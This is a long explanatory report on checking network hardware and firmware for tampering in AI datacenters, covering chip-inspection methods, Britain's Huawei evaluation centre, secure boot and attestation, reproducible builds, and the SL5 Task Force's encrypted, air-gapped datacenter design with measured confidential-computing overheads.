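A chip's power use depends on what it is doing, so two identical microcontrollers (small all-in-one computers) running the same program should produce similar power traces. Extra circuitry or altered code may change the pattern. Thummala and colleagues propose using this to screen microcontrollers. They record the power use of normal devices on a standard task and train a neural network on the recordings. The network then flags any device that deviates, and a laboratory can examine those devices more closely.

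A power-trace test leaves the device intact, uses cheap measuring equipment, and doesn't require the chip's design. Unlike a photograph, a power trace can also reveal altered firmware. Thummala and colleagues say their method needs no trusted hardware, meaning special security features in the chip. But the neural network has to learn from clean devices. If a maker had altered every unit, the network would learn the altered behaviour as normal.

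A Trojan that waits for a rare condition may also leave no trace during a standard task. In *COVERT*, Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) try to trigger such Trojans by studying an open-source processor to find internal events that rarely happen in normal use, then having a language model write programs that cause them. They tried the programs on two other processors, treating their designs as unknown, and triggered more than 80% of the rarest 5% of events on both.

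That result is promising because the method needs neither a clean chip nor the target's design. However, both targets were open-source processors similar to the one Hasan and colleagues had studied. A commercial chip might have rare events that no public design contains, and triggering a Trojan helps only if someone notices its effect.

### Photographing the circuits

To check a chip's circuitry directly, an inspector has to photograph it. The transistors sit in the chip's bottom layer, grouped into small standard blocks called logic cells, with layers of wiring above them. The inspector grinds and etches away silicon from the back until the cells are visible, which destroys the chip, and then photographs them with a scanning electron microscope. Software compares every cell with the design file.

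The best public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They used four chips made at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (smaller numbers mean smaller, more densely packed circuits). Moos had designed the chips for his doctorate, so the team had both the design files and the finished chips.

*Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes a test of physical inspection on four chips. The team couldn't alter finished chips, so one member, Moos, altered the design files instead, making each file differ from its chip in ten places. In each case, four of the differences looked like added cells and six like replaced cells. His colleagues, who didn't know where or what the differences were, found 37 of the 40 among 3.4 million cells. All three they missed were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

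The software also flagged 517 cells that nobody had changed, or about one in 6,600. Dust and debris caused 161 of these false alarms. A person would have to check about 14 unchanged cells for every real change, which is manageable for one chip but tedious for hundreds.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with software that locates the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and compares their pattern in each cell with the pattern for every similar cell type. The software found all the replaced cells, including the three that the first study had missed.

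| Chip | Logic cells | Imaging time | Added cells found in 2023 (false alarms) | Replaced cells found in 2023 (false alarms) | Replaced cells found in 2026 (false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 34 hours | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (136) | 6 of 6 (30) |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 23 hours | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (6) | 6 of 6 (over 5,000) |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 53 hours | 4 of 4 (4) | 6 of 6 (11) | 6 of 6 (16) |
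| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 36 hours | 4 of 4 (17) | 3 of 6 (343) | 6 of 6 (91) |

Dorschel and colleagues write that their method reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their results show a reduction on only two. On the 65-nanometre chip, the method misclassified bright blemishes as vias thousands of times. They suggest using both methods together, because each tends to fail where the other works well.

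Six changes per chip is also a small test. A method that missed 40% of such changes would find all six about one time in 20. And Moos placed the changes at random, whereas a capable attacker would choose changes that are hard to see.

Dorschel and colleagues found pairs of cells that do different things but have identical via patterns. The 28-nanometre chip had five such pairs, the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each, and the 65-nanometre chip had only near matches. Even after software averaged out the noise, cells on the 28-nanometre chip resembled one another more closely than those on the other chips, so a better microscope wouldn't completely solve the problem. The researchers expect the problem to get worse at smaller sizes.

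A designer can avoid the problem by not using the lookalike cells. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded nine cell types from a 28-nanometre design, its area grew by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. This helps against tampering by the factory or by someone who intercepted the design files, but not against a dishonest designer.

The method suits small chips best. The 28-nanometre study covered just under one square millimetre in 36 hours. At that pace, one microscope would need more than three years to cover an 800-square-millimetre switch chip, and modern switch chips have much smaller circuits. The controller inside a transceiver is a more practical target because microcontrollers are usually small and use older manufacturing processes like those in the study.

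Inspectors could also destroy several copies of a chip and image a different layer of each, use microscopes with many electron beams, or scan only the most security-critical part. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest these options in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* for governments that want to check each other's AI hardware, but say the faster ones would cost considerably more.

### Seeing through silicon

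Destroying one chip to check another works only if the two are the same. Sending a part to a laboratory doesn't solve this, because someone could tamper with it on the way back. Huang therefore wants to inspect chips that are already on their circuit boards.

His method works because silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of around 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. An ordinary digital camera can detect some of this light once its infrared filter is removed. The light passes through the back of the chip, reflects off the lowest wiring and returns to the camera. The method doesn't destroy the chip, and a hobbyist can afford the equipment, whereas a laboratory system for similar work costs roughly a million dollars.

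The images show features down to about a micrometre. This is enough to see the size and position of large blocks such as memory, but not the individual logic gates in a 28-nanometre chip, which are about 0.8 micrometres tall. The package has to leave the back of the silicon exposed, as many modern packages do. In a datacenter part, an inspector would often have to remove a heat sink or open a casing first.

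Huang proposes combining infrared images with a chip's self-tests. A self-test can check fine circuitry, but a Trojan might include extra circuitry that fakes the right answers. Infrared images limit how much extra circuitry could go unnoticed. But Huang says infrared and most other kinds of imaging would miss a change to the chemical treatment of a few transistors. Dorschel and colleagues note that special electron microscope techniques can reveal such changes, but covering a whole chip this way would be expensive.

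*On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust*, a 2026 post on Huang's blog bunniestudios, tests what infrared images can reveal about the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre chip whose makers published much of its source code and chose packaging that allows infrared inspection. Huang concludes that the images can rule out any whole extra block of memory. Someone able to customise the chip at the factory might still add a few dozen bytes, but Huang thinks this would be expensive for what it gained.

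The table compares the methods. The times for opening and X-raying a part are rough estimates.

| Method | What it can find | Time for one part | Cost | Does the part survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening and photographing | Added or swapped components | Minutes to hours | Low | Usually, though staff may not want to reinstall it |
| X-ray image | Hidden chips and odd wiring inside packages | Minutes | Moderate | Yes |
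| Power fingerprint | Unusual behaviour caused by hardware or code | Short enough for routine screening, if the method works as intended | Low | Yes |
| Infrared imaging | Extra blocks of circuitry | Several seconds per exposure, and hundreds of images for a detailed view | From a modified camera to about $1 million | Yes |
| Electron microscope images of the cells | Added or replaced logic cells | One to two days for 1 to 2 square millimetres, plus 2 to 5 hours of computing | High | No |
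| Full reverse engineering | Potentially all the circuitry | Days to weeks | Highest | No |

### Compared with what?

Almost every method above depends on a "golden" reference, a design file or part that the inspector already knows is clean. Puschner and colleagues had one because a member of the team had designed the chips, and Huang's 2026 post relied on published source code. Huang writes that with a closed chip, "we don't know what we're looking at, or what we're looking for".

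Hasan and colleagues explain that most ways of finding Trojans require a clean chip, access to the design or the freedom to change it. The buyer of a rival's finished transceiver usually has none of these.

The maker could hand over its design files, but then the buyer would have to check the files as well. Baker and colleagues distinguish confirming that the chip matches the claimed design from confirming that the design contains no back door. The 2023 experiment tested only the first. If the maker had put a Trojan in the original design, the chip would still match the file.

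A buyer can get references for some of a module's chips from companies other than the module maker. Broadcom and Marvell, for instance, have the designs of the signal-processing chips they sell to Chinese module makers, and could tell the buyer whether a chip matches. If the controller is a standard product, the buyer can get another from an independent distributor and compare the two. These checks would expose a substituted or altered chip, but wouldn't help with a controller the module maker designed itself.

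Comparing modules from the same maker is easier still. It can expose a few altered units among many clean ones, including units altered during delivery, but it won't reveal a Trojan that is the same in every module.

*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) proposes a way to detect Trojans without a reference for comparison. It sorts a chip's electromagnetic readings into statistical groups, so that unusual activity stands out from the chip's own normal behaviour. The method would presumably work only if the Trojan became active during the test.

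DARPA, the American military's research agency, has worked on the problem for well over a decade. Its *TRUST* programme set out to check military chips that untrusted companies had designed and made. It measured each technique by its chance of detecting a change and of wrongly flagging a good chip. In each of three one-year phases, researchers had to examine more transistors in less time, with fewer mistakes. TRUST treated any change as a warning sign, whether or not it was malicious, so it too needed something to compare the chip with.

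A later DARPA programme, also called IRIS, tried to work out what a chip does from the chip itself. This approach is more useful to someone buying a rival's chip, but also more difficult. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) describes researchers at the University of Southern California preparing about ten test designs over three years for other teams to examine. In 2014 the programme's manager, Kerry Bernstein, said that checking chips for tampering had become "increasingly difficult" as more production moved to commercial facilities around the world (DARPA, 2014).

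Another DARPA programme, SHIELD, developed a tag a tenth of a millimetre wide to go inside a chip's package. According to DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense*, the tag would prove the chip's origin and record attempts to open or remove it. A DARPA manager told AFCEA, an American military communications association, that each tag cost less than a penny. SHIELD targeted counterfeiters who resell old chips as new, but a hostile manufacturer could put a genuine tag on its own tampered chip.

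The Pentagon has also looked at collecting evidence while a chip is being made. According to the U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report*, the Pentagon was exploring this with a commercial factory for a chip used in military satellite navigation receivers. The approach uses detailed data from each step of design and production, much as chip companies already do for quality control. But a rival state's factory could withhold or falsify the data.

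### How many modules to inspect

An operator with a million modules can't take them all apart. Thummala and colleagues estimate that the most thorough methods take days to weeks per device, so inspecting even 1,000 modules at a week each would take about 19 years of laboratory time. An operator would instead inspect a sample, and the chance of finding a tampered module depends on how many the attacker has altered.

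If a share *p* of a large stock is tampered and the operator picks *n* modules at random, then

chance of picking at least one tampered module = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an operator picks 1,000 modules at random to inspect. If an attacker has altered 1% of all modules, the chance that the sample includes at least one tampered module is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%. If the attacker has altered only one module in 10,000, that chance is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

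For a stock of a million modules, the figures are:

| Tampered modules | Share of the stock | Chance that a sample of 1,000 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | Over 99.99% | About 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | About 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.5% | About 30,000 |
| 10 | 0.001% | 1% | About 260,000 |

These are the chances of picking a tampered module, and the inspector still has to recognise it. If inspection independently catches half of the tampered modules in the sample, checking 1,000 modules gives a 99.3% chance of finding at least one if 1% of the stock has been tampered with. But X-rays won't find a Trojan inside a chip, even if 1,000 modules are checked.

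The inspection methods that could find a tampered part are too slow for large samples. Suppose 1% of an operator's stock were altered. If the operator X-rayed 1,000 modules but photographed the circuits in only ten, the circuit inspection would have a 9.6% chance of including a tampered chip. Thummala and colleagues' middle tier is meant to address this by choosing which parts get the slower inspection.

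Random sampling and comparison between units work best together when tampering is fairly common but not universal. If the maker has altered every module, any sample will contain a tampered one, but the buyer has no clean module to compare it with. If the maker has altered only a few, the buyer has plenty of clean modules, but the sample will probably miss the altered ones.

Sampling is still useful against sabotage, because a maker would have to tamper with many modules to stop a cluster. Tampering with that many creates a real risk of exposure with each delivery. Even a 9.5% chance of exposure per delivery becomes a 39% chance over five deliveries, which might deter a company that depends on foreign customers.

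An attacker who wants data may need to tamper with only a few modules on the right links, such as those between storage and the servers that load the weights. A random sample will almost certainly miss them. The operator can do better by inspecting every module destined for those links, since there might be hundreds of these modules instead of millions.

The operator can also assign modules to links at random after delivery. If ten modules in a million are tampered and 1,000 links are sensitive, the chance that at least one tampered module ends up on a sensitive link is about 1%. Random assignment costs very little and doesn't require anyone to recognise a Trojan. It fails if the attacker can reach the modules after staff have assigned them, or if staff order a replacement for a particular link and install it straight from the box.

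## Can a supplier's firmware be checked?

Photographing every circuit in a transceiver's controller does not reveal the code it runs. To check firmware, an inspector has to read the maker's source code and then confirm that the devices run only that code. Britain spent more than ten years trying to do this with Huawei equipment, in the longest public trial of its kind.

### The centre in Banbury

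Huawei became a big supplier in Britain after winning work on a network upgrade for the telephone company BT in 2004. In 2010 the government and Huawei agreed on safeguards, and that November the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff. But the centre's main obligation was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* notes that the managing director at the time had worked at GCHQ for 40 years.

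The government created the Oversight Board in 2014, after Parliament's intelligence committee asked for closer supervision. A GCHQ director chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy. Each year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre, and mostly found minor problems such as late hardware deliveries.

The centre's staff had Huawei's source code, its products and access to its engineers. They tested products individually and on replicas of British operators' networks. In June 2018, British officials visited Huawei's Shanghai site and chose queries for engineers to run on the live development database. No datacenter operator is publicly known to have similar access to a transceiver maker.

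The centre had 25 staff in 2014 and 39 in 2020. It evaluated five products in 2014 and 42 in 2019, and aimed to look at every relevant product at least once every two years.

### Code that didn't match

A device runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that the maker's computers translate from source code. Anyone who reads the source therefore needs evidence that the binary came from it. HCSEC's test was to build the product from source in Banbury and compare the result with Huawei's released version. The two had to be equivalent, but not necessarily identical in every bit.

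The first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the full code in December 2016 and finished sending it in 2017, three months early. Every new package contained more code than before, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*.

Access to all the code also revealed that Huawei couldn't reliably build the same product twice. Its engineers and the centre worked on four products and at first got only one, a piece of broadband equipment, to build repeatably. No British operator could install that version because it depended on software versions their networks didn't have.

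The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* describes several faults in how Huawei built its software. The build computers still held leftovers from earlier builds. Some of the tools were long out of support and could produce different output from the same input. Components with the same version number differed significantly. HCSEC had described many of these faults in 2016, and Huawei had rejected the findings.

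The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported that the centre had matched eight builds by the end of 2019, but each match was still a special project for Britain rather than a normal result of Huawei's process. The centre also had to analyse separately each of the five versions of Huawei's 5G base station that Britain's four mobile operators ran that year. When American sanctions led Huawei to begin replacing American components, the centre expected to need much more hardware analysis to be equally confident in the new products.

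Uncertainty about whether the tested code matches the code in use mainly undermines clean results, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in one set of code has learned little about a device that may run another. A serious flaw in the source code is still worth investigating, and operators did fix flaws that the centre found. The Strategist's *Huawei*, an Australian commentary, therefore went a little too far in arguing that much of the centre's testing might be irrelevant if the code didn't match.

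### The yearly verdicts

The board published seven reports.

| Report | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, 2016 and 2017 | Risks to national security "sufficiently mitigated" | The centre was competent and independent of Huawei's headquarters |
| 2018 | Only "limited assurance" | Nobody could trace the code on devices back to the code reviewed, and an old operating system was about to lose support |
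| 2019 | Limited assurance | "No material progress" on the 2018 problems, and several hundred flaws and other issues |
| 2020 | Limited assurance | "Serious and systematic defects" remained, despite some matched builds |
| 2021 | "No overall improvement" in quality | Huawei had fixed the specific flaws reported to it, but the centre kept finding similar problems |

The HCSEC Oversight Board gave reassuring verdicts in its 2015 report, its *Annual Report 2016* and its third report, which the government summarised in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). It did so even though the first attempt to match the code had failed in 2011. The downgrade in 2018 therefore probably had more to do with what the centre had learned than with any change in Huawei's products.

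The flaws were mostly basic. One version of Huawei's 4G base station software contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different versions. The next version had only six full copies but still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. Huawei's own rules banned certain unsafe functions for copying data in memory, yet the centre found hundreds of uses of them on a single circuit board that handled outside traffic. In places, programmers had redefined a safe function so that it did the unsafe copying under the safe function's name, and the oversight board suspected that some developers were hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

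Repairs were slow and sometimes made things worse. In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called extraordinary action. Huawei's fix added a command that switched off other protections. Replacing the old operating system took years. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% in 2020, while 23% went out of support. The remaining quarter still needed work, according to the board's *Annual Report 2021*.

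### What the centre did not find

These findings did not show Chinese sabotage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advised the board, said it did not believe state interference had caused the defects. In 2020 it added that, as far as it knew, nobody had exploited the defects reported that year in Britain.

Huawei (2019) went further and claimed that the board's 2019 report confirmed its equipment had no back doors. But the NCSC's statement was only about the defects the centre had found, so it couldn't rule out a back door in code the centre hadn't matched to a device. The board's report said that Huawei's products had no "end-to-end integrity". A back door could also look like one of several hundred careless mistakes.

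Still, the result is better evidence than the absence of any known case of a tampered transceiver. Dozens of vetted specialists had the source code and spent years looking for problems, so they had a fair chance of noticing crude tampering.

The supervision has since declined. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the Telegraph, reported that the government had published no report since 2021, although work in Banbury continued. According to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*, the responsible department has now replaced the committee with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

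A similar centre for transceivers could check firmware more easily, because a module's controller runs a far smaller program than a telephone base station does. But it would need a different rule for reporting flaws. HCSEC normally told Huawei's headquarters about a flaw at the same time as it told the NCSC and the operators, and it could delay the details only in rare cases of national importance. If Sella Nevo is right about China's reporting regulation, such a report could now reach Chinese state hackers before operators had installed a fix.

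### How a device checks its own firmware

Even a perfect review covers only the code that the reviewers saw. Signing and secure start-up are meant to stop a device from running anything else. In a typical design, they work as follows:

1. The maker runs the finished firmware file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different number.
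2. The maker signs that number with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
3. When the device powers on, it first runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip. The chip also holds a hash of the maker's public key in fuses, which nobody can reset. The program and the fuses are the device's root of trust.
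4. The program checks that the public key supplied with the firmware matches the fuses, and then that the signature matches the firmware. If either check fails, the device loads a backup copy or refuses to start.
5. The program compares the firmware's version number with a stored minimum, so that an attacker can't reinstall an old version with a known flaw.
6. Each stage of the firmware checks the next one in the same way before handing over control.

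All of this happens inside the device, where the operator can't see it. Attestation gives the operator a report. Before the device runs each piece of code, it adds that code's hash to a running record:

new record = hash(old record followed by the hash of the next piece of code)

Each record of the code that has run depends on all the earlier records, so code that starts later can't erase the evidence of what ran before it. The operator's computer sends the device a random number, and the device signs the record and the number together, using a key that its maker has certified. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The operator then compares the record with a list of expected values, and can refuse to send weights or encryption keys to a device whose record doesn't match.

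Attestation could spare an operator from checking modules one by one. If a million modules can prove that they run the same firmware file, the operator only has to review that file once. But each device records its firmware as it loads, so attestation may not detect a hacker who breaks in later through a flaw in the running code.

### When the approver is the suspect

A signature shows who approved the code, which protects well against outsiders. Someone who intercepts a switch in the post and installs altered firmware can't sign it, so they would have to find a way around the signature check, as Binarly did on Supermicro's boards. Signatures don't protect against an insider or intruder whose code goes out with the maker's approval, as happened when Juniper shipped an intruder's changes in official releases for years.

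If the maker is hostile, every step above can succeed and still provide very little assurance. The maker holds the signing key, wrote the permanent start-up program, set the fuses, certified the attestation key and usually supplies the list of expected values. Even a flawless independent review of the code wouldn't help if the chip ran one program while reporting the hash of another. Only a root of trust from someone other than the maker can deal with that.

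Some designs require both the supplier and the owner to sign each firmware update. The owner can then hold back an update until someone has examined it, so the supplier can't quickly send new code to every machine. This doesn't protect against a back door that was already there on delivery.

### Open designs and outside review

Several projects aim to provide a root of trust that no single company controls. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, a group in which datacenter companies share hardware designs. Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip makers can build into processors, AI accelerators and network chips. It records which firmware the chip loads and signs the chip's attestation reports. Its design is public, and it lets the chip's owner sign the firmware alongside the maker. ASPEED, the Taiwanese company that makes most of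 the world's management-controller chips, has built Caliptra into its AST2700.

OpenTitan, led by Google and the British non-profit lowRISC, is a design for a complete security chip. Such a chip can sit beside a management controller and check the controller's firmware before letting it start. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes a chip based on the design.

An open design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. But it gives an inspector the clean reference that buyers of closed chips lack.

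The Open Compute Project has also run a review programme called SAFE since 2023. Approved security companies read a device's source code and publish a short report with the hash of the version they reviewed and the flaws that remain. The operator can compare this hash with the device's attestation report to check that the device is running the reviewed version, a link that HCSEC struggled for years to establish. Sceptics will dislike that the maker pays for the review, as with HCSEC. SAFE is also voluntary, so the makers that most need a review are the least likely to request one.

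Switches have the most mature open software. SONiC, which Microsoft began and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is an operating system for switches from many makers. An operator can erase the original software and install its own build of SONiC. Outsiders can also examine the SONiC code that reads a transceiver's memory. This matters because the argument that a transceiver is unlikely to infect its host assumes that the host handles this data safely. However, the software that drives the forwarding chip usually comes from the chip company as a closed binary.

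| Part | Open software or firmware | Root of trust from another party | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transceiver | None in common use | None in common use; the maker supplies the module's key and certificate | Possible through SAFE if the maker agrees |
| Switch | SONiC for the operating system, but not for the forwarding chip's firmware | Depends on the model | Anyone can read SONiC; closed parts depend on their makers |
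| Management controller | OpenBMC on many servers | Caliptra in ASPEED's newer chip, or a separate security chip | Anyone can read OpenBMC; SAFE is open to makers of closed firmware |

These tools cover management controllers best and transceivers worst. That is roughly the right order of priority, because a controller can do much more than a transceiver, but transceivers are also the parts most likely to be Chinese, and they get the least independent checking.

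### Builds that others can repeat

Huawei's problem with matching code has a known solution, the reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same binary, bit for bit. Several independent parties can then build the product and compare hashes. If one hash differs, somebody's tools or files have changed. Making builds reproducible is tedious, because build tools often insert the date, the folder name or files in a random order. But volunteers at Debian, a free operating system, have done it for most of its thousands of packages, so a company with Huawei's resources could do it too.

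A supplier can have its firmware checked without publishing the code by letting a trusted inspector rebuild the firmware in private, as Huawei did in Banbury.

Reproducible builds would have been useful against the SolarWinds intruders, who altered the software while the company was building it, because anyone rebuilding it from the clean source would have got a different file. They wouldn't have exposed the Juniper intruder, who changed the source itself, because every rebuild would have included the change. The Oversight Board likewise warned in its 2019 report that matching source to binary offers no assurance about quality or security.

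The compiler, the program that turns source code into a binary, can also be compromised. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed that a compiler could insert a back door that appeared in nobody's source code. If every inspector uses a compromised compiler from the supplier, their builds will all match and all contain the back door. Building with a second compiler from an unrelated source makes the back door much harder to hide.

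### Lists of parts

A bill of materials lists what a product contains. A software list names the libraries and their versions, and a hardware list names the chips and the companies that made them. Both help a buyer trace where the code and parts came from. A hardware list could show who made the controller in a module that carries an American label. When a flaw in a common library becomes public, an operator with good software lists can find the affected machines in minutes.

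For Huawei's base station, an entry for OpenSSL in such a list would have missed the files that Huawei's programmers had copied from the library and modified. Two components with the same name and version number could have different contents, so even an honest list would have been wrong about what was running. A dishonest maker can leave its implant off the list, and a signature only confirms who wrote the list. To catch the omission, the buyer would have to open the module or rebuild its firmware.

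## Can a datacenter be secure with network parts it does not trust?

Inspection and firmware review can't establish that a part is safe if its maker is determined to deceive the buyer. An operator can instead assume that any switch or transceiver may be compromised, and design the datacenter so that a compromised part has access to little information and can't send it anywhere.

Under the security approach called zero trust, being inside the building or on the right network does not by itself give anyone access. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, recommend zero trust for AI datacenters and warn that states target networking gear to install back doors. They write that zero trust keeps an attacker from stealing the model even after compromising one component. That is true if the component is a transceiver that carries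 only encrypted data, but not if it is a processor that has to read the weights to use them, so the operator must still trust some parts.

Building secure datacenters with untrusted network parts may be the AI industry's quickest option. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) argued that there was no time to move the hardware supply chain to the United States, so other protections would have to compensate. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which has since published the most detailed public design for such a datacenter.

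### Two zones and an air gap

The task force is a non-profit group of security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and datacenter operators. It released version 0.1 of its draft standard in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. The draft supplements NIST's general catalogue of security controls and covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as those involving buildings and chips. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

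The draft describes two nested zones. The outer one, the SL5 network, is air-gapped but can span several sites joined by encrypted links. Inside it are the weight enclaves, each within a single facility. Every system that works directly with the weights runs in an enclave, whether for training, answering requests or studying how the model works. Enclaves can run only code that staff have tested and signed. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves stay outside the enclaves, in confined environments.

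Thiergart and colleagues' rule is that enclaves can't connect to one another over a network. Any transfer too big for an enclave's outgoing limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This rule conflicts with how some companies want to train models. Guo and Tomlinson describe Microsoft joining distant datacenters by dedicated fibre so they can work on one model almost in real time. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their rule may make such training infeasible, and speculate that enclaves could instead exchange updates once a day on physical media.

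Of the draft's measures, the air gap most limits what a rival's network hardware can do, though it protects much better against theft than against sabotage. Every confirmed spying operation through tampered equipment needed a path out, which an air gap removes. An air gap also stops outsiders from signalling a part to act at a chosen moment. But staff still bring in training data, spare parts and firmware updates, which could carry malicious code. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control systems had no internet connection.

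It also limits what the site can be used for. The draft is mainly for a developer that uses its best models for in-house research, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to become worth more than selling access to customers. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart listed as an open question whether an SL5 site could keep answering users' requests at all.

### What the draft asks of each part

| Part | What the draft requires |
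|---|---|
| AI processors in weight enclaves | A root of trust and attestation; memory that the rest of the server can't read; encrypted links to other processors; signed firmware and programs only; tamper protection; tests of a sample before acceptance |
| Encryption devices between sites | Two in a row from different suppliers, each validated to Level 3 of the US government's standard for encryption modules |
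| The boundary of each enclave | A physical limit on outgoing data |
| Switches, transceivers, network cards and server boards | General supply-chain rules, such as supplier reviews, physical inspection of critical parts and varied suppliers where feasible |

The draft sets no requirement specific to transceivers or switches, so it is looser than RAND's supplier rule for SL5, which, read strictly, would bar a rival's modules. Under the draft, a Chinese module would have to pass continuous reviews of its supplier's security and trustworthiness. Under the NIST text the draft builds on, those reviews include foreign ownership and influence, so a cautious reviewer might well refuse the module. But protecting the weights doesn't depend on that refusal, because the AI processors encrypt the data before it reaches the module.

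### What a switch or transceiver is left with

Before two AI processors exchange data, each attests its identity and firmware to the other, using a key stored in its hardware. They then agree on a secret encryption key. The sender uses this key to turn a block of data into ciphertext, which looks random to anyone without the key. It also attaches an authentication tag, a short number calculated from the ciphertext and the key. After the block crosses the network, the receiver recalculates the tag and decrypts the block if the two tags match, or discards it if they differ.

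Even a transceiver built to read packets at full speed would get only ciphertext, and a switch would get only ciphertext and an address. If either device alters the contents, the packet's authentication tag no longer matches and the sender has to resend it. Tampering with packets inside the network would therefore slow a training run without corrupting it.

Which parts the operator still has to trust depends on where the encryption happens:

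| Where encryption happens | What still handles readable data | What handles only ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| Switch ports | Switches, network cards and servers | Transceivers and fibre between those switches |
| Network card | The card and its server | Transceivers and switches |
| Server's main processor | The main processor and AI processors | Network card, transceivers and switches |
| AI processor | The AI processors at each end | Everything between them, including the server's main processor |

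Each option in this table would stop a transceiver from reading traffic on the links that option covers. The draft chooses the option in the last row, partly because its threat model includes an attacker who controls the server itself. Only the AI processor may decrypt the data, and it has to encrypt its results before the rest of the server can see them.

Processors on sale don't fully meet this requirement. NVIDIA removed encryption from the links between processors in a protected mode for servers with eight of its older H100 or H200 processors, to improve performance. The server's four internal switch chips attest their configuration instead, so this mode still requires trusting part of the network. NVIDIA's later Blackwell processors do encrypt those links, but Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell relies on the server's main processor to keep its memory private. NVIDIA's *Confidential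 AI Solutions* describes the newer Vera Rubin system, which extends the protected zone across a rack of 72 AI processors.

Transceivers mostly carry traffic between racks, outside even that larger zone. To protect those links, an operator would need encryption in the network cards or the servers' main processors, or AI processors that can protect data all the way to another rack.

### What the encryption costs

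Confidential computing, which isolates a program and its data inside the hardware, is the product closest to the draft's design. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the best-documented measurements, comparing the same jobs run with and without protection on one server with eight B200 processors.

Protection reduced the server's output by 1 to 3% when it was answering requests with well-chosen settings, but by 30 to 40% with standard software. Most of the difference comes from small commands, because each command from the main processor to an AI processor crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In an artificial test with 181 commands per step, protection made the work take 2.4 times as long. Bundling all the commands into one reduced the slowdown to 4%.

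The overhead for training was 10 to 13%, and better settings may not help much, because the processors spend much of their time exchanging results and every byte they exchange must be encrypted.

Other measurements are less encouraging. Tinfoil (2026), which sells confidential computing for AI, found that the protection slowed training on Blackwell processors by 18 to 32%. It also lengthened the delay between words in a model's answers by about 1% to over 100%, and the increase was largest when few people were using the model. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that answers took 21 to 30% longer on a single older processor. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) traces the slowdown on two kinds of Blackwell machine to the protected path for data rather than the AI processor's arithmetic. NVIDIA, however, reports minimal losses on its B300 system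 once a model is running steadily.

| Measured by | Work | Loss with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests, well configured | 1–3% of output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests, standard software | 30–40% of output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training | 10–13% |
| Tinfoil | Training | 18–32% of speed |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* | Answering requests | 21–30% longer wait |

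The lowest slowdown estimates come from NVIDIA, which sells the processors, and from Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, so both sources have an interest in low figures. Asad and Grunseid's explanation for the wide range is still convincing, because the same hardware gave both the best and the worst results. A 54-day training run like the one Meta described in 2024 would take around 60 days on their figures and nearly 80 on Tinfoil's worst.

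These results don't directly cover the traffic that goes through transceivers. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server and left out traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to protect under confidential computing. They also assumed the protection works and didn't test it against an attacker. The overhead of protecting the links that most concern critics of Chinese modules therefore remains uncertain, although network cards with built-in encryption may reduce it.

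### What encryption leaves exposed

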